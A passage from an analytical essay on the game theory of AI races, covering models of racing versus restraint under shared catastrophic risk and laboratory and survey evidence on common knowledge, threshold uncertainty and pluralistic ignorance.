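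- restraining is worth at most 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.2;
- racing against the same odds is worth 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.

A races, and if B has the same doubt about A, B races too. Each then gets −2, although both believe in the danger and would have got 4 each if both had held back.

Even if a spy assures A that B is worried, A may still race. If A also learns that B sees only a 40 per cent chance that A is worried, A can work out that B will race, and so A races too. A joint public statement could remove both doubts at once if each side believed it, but both sides racing would still be a stable outcome.

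In the other two rows of the table, A's choice doesn't depend on what it believes about B. With chances of 0.05 and 0.10, A races even if it is certain that B shares its fears. With 0.15 and 0.30, A's private knowledge of the danger is enough to make it hold back, even if it is certain that B thinks the danger is a hoax, because A loses 3 by holding back alone and would lose 4 by joining the race.

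### Known and unknown thresholds

The economist Scott Barrett found a related pattern in a 2013 model of climate treaties. If countries know the level of emissions that would trigger a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth enough to them, a treaty only has to coordinate them. If they are unsure where the threshold lies, they typically free-ride, each leaving the effort to others.

In a simple example, ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 1, and each cut spares every country 0.3 of gradual damage. If all ten cut, each spends 1 and avoids 3 of damage. But each country's own cut saves it only 0.3, so none cuts. The incentives change if a catastrophe will also do 5 of damage to every country unless all ten cut. If the other nine are cutting, the tenth spends 1 to avoid 5.3 of damage, so it cuts too. If any other country is not cutting, its own cut can't prevent the catastrophe, so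 it doesn't cut. It is therefore stable for all ten to cut and also for none to cut, as in an assurance game.

Suppose instead that the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1, which is worth 0.5 to the country making it. Adding the 0.3, the country gets back 0.8 from a cut that costs it 1, so no country cuts, although each would be 7 better off if all did. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does much less harm in Barrett's model. In the example, a loss equally likely to be 2 or 8 has the same average of 5 and leads to the same choices. Laboratory experiments have since tested his predictions.

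The ten countries would still free-ride even if they had common knowledge of the danger, the costs and every probability. This is a serious problem for agreements about AI, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Free-riding also depends on the number of rivals. With only two countries, and one or two cuts equally likely to be needed, each cut would remove half the risk, a benefit of 2.5, so both would cut without any agreement. Two leading AI developers may therefore have more reason for restraint than ten would.

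### How much the racers know

In models of the AI race, the players usually all understand the danger, but how much they know about one another's progress varies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, supposed that each team gives up some of its capability for safety, and that the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that a disaster affects all firms equally, giving each a payoff of zero.

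The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. In the simplest case, there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and each considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead. If it chose more, the team behind could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. A lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The average over all possible leads is 67 per cent.

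If neither team knows anything about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows its own capability, the average chance is 67 per cent, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety to stay in contention, and stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead. *Racing to the precipice* reports more broadly that information increases the risk, a result it calls surprising, and that extra teams and extra enmity can increase it too.

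Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) took up the same question, in work that Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full racing. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can see the other's capability and the threshold.

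When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing means that firms that are level with each other stay at the safety threshold and advance only as fast as it does. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. These ranges resemble the three rows of the shared-loss table, although the firms now react to each other over time.

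Suppose two level firms in the model start at the threshold, and profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Both firms are then better off pacing together if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. Each is still tempted to race alone, because a firm that pulls ahead also takes profit from its rival. The racing equilibrium also persists when safety research speeds up, even if it advances almost as fast as the firms can. But the model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about harm to society.

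Hidden progress makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer comes from a model in which teams choose only once, so they can use information about who is ahead only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, and under some conditions the threat of future racing gives each a reason to hold back now. Verification is therefore useful in their model, but it has no role when teams choose only once.

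Rivals may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states know the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control, but neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. If that harm is small enough compared with the prize, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is very large, both pause. In between, they may be in an assurance game, but if the gap is wide, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races for a chance to overtake, despite common knowledge of the danger.

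Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly think that losing control would do great harm. In an assurance game, a state that comes to share this view will pause only if it thinks its rival has come to share it too.

### Why a shared loss may not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In the model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Both know its value, its cost and the risk. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, costs 10 to deploy, and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is not safe, each state loses 1,000.

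- Leading is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.
- Following is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Leading is better by 70. If the disaster cost 2,000, the figures would be −330 and −400, and leading would still be better by 70, because the expected loss appears on both sides and cancels out. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe does not deter the racers, and that smaller disasters will not work as warnings, because the winner still takes everything. If so, even the most public disaster would not change the racers' behavior.

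The incentive to race is stronger if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If a state gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, leading has an extra benefit of 100, which is the difference in probability (0.1) multiplied by the size of the disaster (1,000). Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Two governments therefore have a stronger reason to race if they openly agree that AGI could be ruinous, but each trusts only itself to build it, than if they have never thought about the danger.

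Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys. With the numbers above, it is worth 0 to each, far better than −130. Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The cancellation therefore shows that a shared loss cannot deter a side that is sure its rival will go ahead and thinks its own restraint would not lower the risk, but not that two sides who could both still stop would refuse to.

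In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider the choice before the race begins. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

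Cumulative risk can be hard to act on because each step may still look worth taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are unsafe in a round even do better than two who are safe, by 2 to 1. But over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players therefore do better by staying safe once the accumulated risk passes about 13 per cent.

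### The dispute over which game the AI race is

Many people who think AI is dangerous also think nobody can risk stopping. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this view as a prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against it. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the view in 2024. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean never catching up.

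The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons and keep them for retaliation, whereas building a superintelligence, if it is dangerous, would already amount to using it. A side that holds back would then have no way to respond if its rival secretly built a safe system. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

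*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post whose author teaches philosophy, quotes both arguments and replies with a calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets *W* if it keeps control, and suffers a loss of *D* if it does not. Building alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint when the probability of losing control is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

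If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. When the probability of doom is above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The post points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race to a rival, so fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

That is correct, but fear of losing still affects how much assurance each side needs. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and that either side is equally likely to win if both race. At an 11 per cent risk of doom, just above the threshold, a side should restrain only if it is about 90 per cent confident that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when the risk is about 18 per cent, and to 44 per cent when it is 20 per cent. If losing is worth −5 instead, the required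 confidence at a 20 per cent risk is 71 per cent. Ash's worry therefore means that the two sides would have to trust each other more, or verify more, but it doesn't make an agreement impossible.

The numbers for *W* and *D* can also be disputed. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that a leader who hopes superintelligence will end ageing may believe that winning decides whether they die or live more or less forever. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure.

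Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, supports the prisoner's dilemma reading only if racing is each side's best choice whatever the others do. He adds, in an argument that goes back to Schelling, that if the gain from racing is fixed and each of *N* parties bears only a share of the harm, adding parties makes racing more tempting. This describes pollution better than human extinction, where every party suffers the whole loss. But Barrett's uncertain threshold gives a separate reason to expect more trouble with more parties, because each then has less influence on whether the disaster happens.

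Other writers reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma, or assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, as the racers assume, a race would bring grave risks of war and loss of control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In an assurance game, restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that the other will also show restraint.

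Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to inferring which game the players are in from their behaviour. In the paper's example, groups race to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that they race does not show that racing is in their interest. The objection is sound, since two sides in an assurance game also race if each expects the other to. An outsider watching them cannot tell whether they want to win or are only afraid to stop, and the two sides may be unable to tell this about each other.

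In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what prevents the heads of four leading AI companies, all of whom have warned of the danger, from agreeing to pause. If their race is an assurance game, each needs to know that the others see the danger and that they would stop if the rest did. A warning that AI is dangerous shows only the first. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, they would need something that changes the payoffs, such as penalties or a credible threat of sabotage.

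Much then depends on what each side expects of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that when one side races, it encourages the other to race too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

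People who agree that AI is dangerous may also disagree about what the danger is. In October 2026, a working group that Conitzer joined at an AI safety event tried to list the conditions for letting AI improve itself. All its members were sceptical of the idea, but their conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they had fundamentally different scenarios in mind. Governments could have the same difficulty. If one puts the chances of disaster at 0.05 and 0.10 and the other at 0.15 and 0.20, they can truthfully declare jointly that AI threatens them both. But the first will still race, and the second will race too because it knows the first's estimates.

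## Laboratory experiments on shared knowledge and shared disaster

Outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure whether two rivals are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can control what each player knows about the others' knowledge. Such experiments show that people often act together without common knowledge, although having it makes them more willing to try. They also show that groups with common knowledge of a danger often fail to prevent it, especially when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

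### Loudspeakers and messengers

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) compared common knowledge with lower orders of knowledge in an assurance game. Each participant could play safe alone or attempt a joint venture that paid more, but only if the partner attempted it too. Some pairs learned the payoffs separately, which gave them private knowledge. Others learned them from a messenger who informed both partners, which gave them shared knowledge of the second or third order. A loudspeaker that both partners could hear gave the rest common knowledge.

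The four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. About 15 per cent of those with private knowledge tried to cooperate (Harvard Gazette, *Understanding common knowledge*, 2015), compared with about 50 per cent of those with shared knowledge (Medical Xpress, 2015). Common knowledge raised the share further.

In 2019 Peters and colleagues repeated one of the experiments by Thomas and colleagues with new participants and found the same order:

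| What the participant knew | Share who chose to work together |
|---|---|
| The payoffs only (private knowledge) | 39% |
| Second-order knowledge | 43% |
| Third-order knowledge | 55% |
| Common knowledge | 70% |

Differences this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. But the replication kept 247 people and excluded 345, so it is weaker evidence than its statistics suggest.

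If two people decide independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of joining when they have common knowledge, both join about half the time. With private knowledge, each has a 39 per cent chance of joining, and both join about 15 per cent of the time. Common knowledge therefore makes joint action about three times as likely, but about half of pairs still fail. Pairs who succeed with private knowledge take a risk, because neither person can be sure that the other has heard of the opportunity.

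In a later review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019), De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues conclude that people are highly sensitive to the difference between common knowledge and lesser kinds of knowledge. Their examples include innuendo, charity and whether bystanders help. They chose situations structured as coordination games, so the review cannot show whether common knowledge would help rivals in a prisoner's dilemma.

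Two other findings from this line of research fit the theory less well. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) note in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* that participants had trouble telling one order of shared knowledge from another, and that their willingness to cooperate did not vary with the payoffs, although in theory it should have.

### The canteen dilemma

Bolander and colleagues tested whether people can tell common knowledge from a large but finite number of orders of knowledge ("I know that you know", and so on). In the game they invented, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. The two do best if both go to the canteen before 9:00 and almost as well if both go to their offices. They do very badly if they split up, or if either goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

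In the main experiment, 680 online workers played up to ten rounds, each starting with $10. Players also stated how sure they were of choosing the same place as their colleague, and those who said they were very certain lost more if they were wrong. At the highest level of certainty, a player lost 1 cent if both chose the canteen, 2 cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if they chose differently.

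The safe strategy follows from the same reasoning as in the electronic mail game. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the canteen is risky because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must then allow for a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and avoids the canteen for this reason, and so on back to 8:10. However early the two arrive, they never have common knowledge that both are in time. Two players who always went to the office, and said they were sure of it, would each finish ten rounds with $9.80.

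Hardly anyone played this way. About 90 per cent of players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The online workers kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs completed all ten rounds with money left. Two groups of students in Denmark, totalling 122 people, played up to 30 rounds and did only somewhat better. Neither the workers nor the students moved towards the safe strategy with experience. Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants said that if one of two colleagues arrived at 8:10, the two would have common knowledge that they were in time. Fewer than 4 per cent said that no arrival time was safe.

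Bolander and colleagues call this mistake the curse of shared knowledge. But going to the canteen at 8:40 was sensible, given how the other players behaved. The colleague was equally likely to arrive at 8:30, when at least nine in ten players chose the canteen, or at 8:50, when half did. A player who arrived at 8:40 and chose the canteen would therefore match the colleague about 70 per cent of the time. Both players lost money if they split up, whichever of them had gone to the office, so anyone who worked out the proof and acted on it alone would usually have lost.

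Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time, even though they lacked common knowledge that both were in time. The same confidence hurt them in other rounds. When either colleague arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. If rivals reason in the same way, they can cooperate successfully while both are well within the limit of safety, then fail suddenly when one of them gets close to it.

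### How people recognise a public event

People could not act on common knowledge if they had to think through each layer of it (I know, you know that I know, and so on). In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants treated a public event as a shortcut. They read stories or watched cartoons in which two people, Edward and Sally, saw something happen, such as a coffee spill in a library. Sometimes the two saw it openly together, and sometimes a bookshelf hid them from each other. Participants then rated how sure they were that Edward held beliefs, up to six layers deep, about what Sally knew of his knowledge.

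When the event in the stories was public, the 60 participants gave an average certainty of 88 out of 100 that Edward knew about it, and 73 for the belief with six layers. The researchers also wrote a belief with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether it would be justified. About 90 per cent of the 57 people who watched the cartoons agreed that it would be justified if the spill was public. This is close to Lewis's account, in which one event gives people reason to believe every layer without having to think of each one.

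Some participants also inferred common knowledge where there was none. About 18 per cent accepted the 18-layer belief when neither character could see the other. De Freitas and colleagues report that two of the three researchers made a similar error while designing the cartoon study, crediting a character with one layer too many until the third noticed. Governments could likewise assume common knowledge of a danger that each has discussed only in private.

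### Public and private signals

If joint action strictly required common knowledge, groups with only private information should do much worse than groups with public information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) tested this in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. The game imitated an attack by traders on a currency, but the students saw only two options, A and B.

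Option A paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. Option B paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it, and otherwise nothing. The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90, and a higher *Y* meant that fewer people had to choose B. In most sessions, for example, B needed 10 of the 15 students when *Y* was 40. In 13 sessions every student saw *Y*. In the other 12, each student saw only a private estimate of *Y*, which could be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction.

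With 20 points for A, the theory of global games predicts that students with private estimates should switch to B at an estimate of about 42. With public information, it allows a switch at any value from 20 to 76. The groups behaved much more alike than this suggests:

| Points for A | B began to succeed at, with public information | With private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 44 |
| 50 | 53 | 55 |

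These averages come from sessions with first-time players and the more demanding rule for B. Across all sessions, public information lowered the switching point by about 2.5 points, which made joint success about 3 percentage points more likely. The published version of the study, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), also reports "only small differences in behavior". In an earlier experiment, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference.

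Heinemann and colleagues say that people rarely reason through more than three layers of belief, so public information does not usually become common knowledge in the full sense. A defender of the strict claim could therefore reply that even the public groups lacked common knowledge, but that would mean they too managed to act together without it.

The students in the public sessions behaved as if each had estimated the chance that any other student would choose B. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, later studied games between unequal players. A simple rule that treats every split of players between the two actions as equally likely predicted their choices better than the full theory did. This supports the suggestion that governments may rely on one estimate of what a rival will do, rather than on a long series of beliefs about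 beliefs.

Common knowledge made much more difference in Thomas and colleagues' experiment than in Heinemann and colleagues', probably because private knowledge meant something different in each. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, a participant with private knowledge did not know whether the partner knew about the payoffs. In Heinemann and colleagues' sessions, every student knew that all the others had a fairly good estimate, and the students saw the results after each round. Once rivals are confident that everyone is informed, making the information fully public may add little.

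### Knowledge and thresholds together

*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with a total of 5,580 online participants, that varied both what players knew and how hard it was for them to succeed. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) gives the details.

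Each player in a group of six could keep 30 cents or put it into a common pot. If enough players contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money. The number of contributors required was two, four or six. Players with common knowledge learned that everyone had seen the same instructions. Each player with private knowledge learned that only they could be certain of the number required.

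In every experiment, more people contributed with common knowledge than without it (76 per cent against 69, 80 against 74, and 83 against 78). The effect did not vary consistently with the number of contributors required. Common knowledge seems to have worked by raising the number of others each player expected to contribute, because the effect disappeared once Deutchman and colleagues controlled for that expectation. This evidence is not conclusive, since people who have decided to contribute may assume that others will too.

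A small change in each person's behaviour can matter a good deal when everyone has to take part. When all six contributions were necessary in the first experiment, 65 per cent of participants contributed with private knowledge and 78 per cent with common knowledge. If six people choose independently at these rates, the probability that all of them contribute rises from about 8 to 23 per cent. In the third experiment, where contributions were highest, it rises from about 24 to 38 per cent, although the difference in individual contribution rates there could have been due to chance.

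These experiments come closer to the problem of a shared catastrophe than the other common-knowledge experiments described so far, but they do not include a catastrophe. When a group fell short, a player who had kept the 30 cents lost nothing. To fully combine common knowledge with disaster, researchers would need to threaten every player with a heavy loss, announce the threat publicly to some groups and privately to others, and vary its probability.

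### A disaster that everyone can see coming

Experiments on climate change do put every player at risk of a loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players receive €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a simulated climate catastrophe wipes out all their savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

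If all six contribute €2 in each round, they reach the target and keep €20 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Reaching the target therefore leaves players clearly better off than contributing nothing only at the 90 per cent risk. At that risk, the game resembles an assurance game, because a player does best to pay if all the others pay their share, but nobody can reach the target alone.

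Even at the 90 per cent risk, only about half of the groups reached the target. Most groups across the experiment failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that the majority missed by a small margin, so they paid most of the cost of preventing the catastrophe and still faced the risk of it.

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied how precisely players knew the threshold for avoiding disaster. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of the five treatments had ten groups of ten people. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

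With the threshold at exactly 150, each player would finish with €32.50 if everyone bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, and with €16 if nobody bought any. When the threshold was uncertain, one player's chip reduced the probability of disaster only a little. The table's middle column gives a player's expected value from buying one more chip when the group's total is inside the uncertain range.

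| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed, otherwise €0.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip cost €1, so when the threshold was uncertain, buying one was worthwhile only in the treatment with the narrowest range of possible thresholds. That was also the only treatment with an uncertain threshold in which any group succeeded. The results closely match Barrett's theory, in which an uncertain threshold brings back the incentive to free-ride.

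In practice, people may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues gave some of their 240 participants a warning halfway through a ten-round game. At the start, the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning that narrowed this to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably so. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not have this effect. A warning that the danger from AI is getting closer may therefore do little unless it is fairly precise about how much closer.

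Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they know a catastrophe is possible, even if they don't know what threshold would trigger it, than when they expect only gradual damage.

In these climate experiments, all players in a group receive the same information about the rules, the possible loss and its probability. Researchers treat that information as common knowledge in every treatment, so the experiments cannot show whether common knowledge is necessary for cooperation, but they are good evidence that it is not sufficient. In Barrett and Dannenberg's three widest ranges, all 30 groups knew they faced a ruinous loss, and none avoided it. Half of Milinski and colleagues' groups failed at the highest risk, even though players had good reason to cooperate if they expected the others to.

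### What pledges did

Before contributing, each of Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a nonbinding proposal for the group's target and a nonbinding pledge of a personal contribution. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, people in threshold experiments of this kind mostly propose, pledge and contribute similar amounts when they know the threshold. When the threshold is uncertain, they pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge.

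This supports Pinker's point that promises are self-reinforcing in a stag hunt but empty in a prisoner's dilemma. The same procedure of proposals and pledges worked in the treatment where keeping one's word was worthwhile and failed in the one where it wasn't.

Pledges can be very effective when the threshold is known. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, added proposals and pledges to Milinski's game. They also made the loss certain, at 90 per cent of each player's savings, so the average loss was the same as at Milinski's highest risk. When the threshold was known, all of their groups reached it, compared with about half of Milinski's groups at that risk. These were separate experiments, so something other than the pledges may explain part of the difference.

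Tavoni and colleagues tested pledges more directly, in an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe. For three rounds, a computer made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. When players then made their own choices, groups tended to continue this pattern. When players could make pledges, the rich could signal that they would make up for their earlier inaction, and groups were much more likely to avoid catastrophe. Rivals who have been racing for years could similarly use a declaration to signal that they will now act differently.

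*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players persevere when their group was falling behind, but genuine free riders ignored it. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players, like AI developers today, did not know the odds of each possible threshold. Early signals of willingness to contribute also helped groups in that experiment.

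### Students, strangers and small sums

In these experiments, players who were paid had between 30 cents and about €40 at stake. Bolander and colleagues' students played for no money and still behaved much like the online workers, so differences this small may not matter much. Nobody can test how the same people would behave if their lives were at stake. Leaders with a country to protect may demand far more confidence in a rival than a student who could lose only a small sum.

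Most participants were students or online workers, who may reason less carefully than a government with professional analysts. Training made some difference in the canteen game. The students who did best were taking a course on AI and systems of interacting agents, and they lost about half as much per round as the online workers, but they too kept going to the canteen at 8:40. Deutchman also found that by the age of six, children use common knowledge to coordinate, which suggests that the effect of common knowledge does not depend on education.

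Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played only once, so they had no chance to see whether others kept their pledges. Governments deal with each other for decades and can sometimes inspect each other's behaviour. An arms race also involves fewer governments than most of these groups had players. Heinemann and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which pairs settled on the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had succeeded in other versions of the game. Two leading powers may therefore find it easier to coordinate than these results suggest.

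Two other differences make cooperation easier in the laboratory than in a real race. The players had no reason to doubt the threat, because the experimenter announced it and would carry it out. Rival governments can question each other's evidence or suspect that a warning is a trick to slow them down. The players also gained nothing by getting ahead of one another. A player who refused to contribute saved only a few euros, but a government that races while its rival holds back may hope for a lasting military advantage.

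## Surveys and field studies of what people think others believe

Outside experiments, people have to guess how many others share their fears, and on climate change they guess far too low. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. The three laboratory heads who each kept their worries private are a small example.

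Researchers measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and what percentage of the population they think shares it, then comparing the average guess with the true percentage. Suppose that 69 per cent of a population would give up some income to avert a danger, but only if they expected at least half of the population to do the same. That is enough people to meet the condition, but if they think only 43 per cent are willing, none of them will give anything.

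### The gap on climate change

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They found that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of others in their country would say the same, and guesses were too low in every country, according to Our World in Data.

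In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate national opinion. They took the true figures from polls a Yale University programme ran in the same year.

| | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to the public as tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
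| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support the Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs policies | 66% | 38% |

On each question, about eight in ten people or more guessed too low. Democrats, Republicans and independents all underestimated support, as did residents of every state. People estimated support in their own state no more accurately than in the country as a whole. Yale had been publishing polls like these for years, so publishing a figure does not ensure that people know it.

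Part of the gap may arise because people with no idea guess 50 per cent, which makes any large majority look underestimated. Many guesses did cluster around 50 per cent, but others clustered around 25, and all the averages were well below 50, so guessing the midpoint can't explain the whole gap.

People may also exaggerate their own support to look good. Sparkman and colleagues used the same policy descriptions as the Yale polls, so that an attractive description would raise both people's guesses and the support measured in the polls. Using the same descriptions does not correct the error if people exaggerate their own support but judge others realistically. The problem is probably worse in the survey by Andre and colleagues, because people can tell an interviewer they would give up 1 per cent of their income without having to do it.

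In an article from Princeton University (2022), Sparkman argues that the gap matters because people who support a policy but think others oppose it conclude that little can be done in a democracy. The surveys alone cannot show that this happens. In *Beliefs about whose beliefs*, a study of a Chinese policy to replace coal with gas, people who thought their friends, family and compatriots supported such measures were more likely to support the policy themselves, even after the researchers accounted for people's own views on the environment. But supporters may assume that others agree with them. In the American survey, Republicans, who are less likely to support climate policies, gave estimates of others' support that were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats' estimates.

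### What happens when people learn the true figures

Experiments can separate the two explanations by correcting some people's guesses and leaving others alone. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports six surveys of ordinary citizens, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All these groups underestimated support for climate action, and their guesses leaned towards their own opinions. Correcting people's beliefs about others raised support for climate policy. This is some evidence that the misperception holds support down, but only in what people say in a survey, which is much easier to change than what they do.

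Correcting a person's guess about what others believe also falls well short of creating common knowledge. A woman who learns that most of her neighbours share her view may still think that they do not know this about one another, and so expect them to keep enforcing a rule that few of them support.

*Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan. Before the experiment, about 92 per cent of a representative sample of the women wanted women to be more active in politics. On average, the women guessed that 69 per cent of women wanted this, and that their neighbours would put the figure at 61 per cent. The misperception therefore grew with each order of belief.

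Some of the women then heard one expert's estimate that seven in ten people in the country wanted women to be more active, while others heard another expert's estimate of one in ten. Half of each group also heard that many of their neighbours had received the same information. A few days later, a local organisation held a real community meeting and recorded who came.

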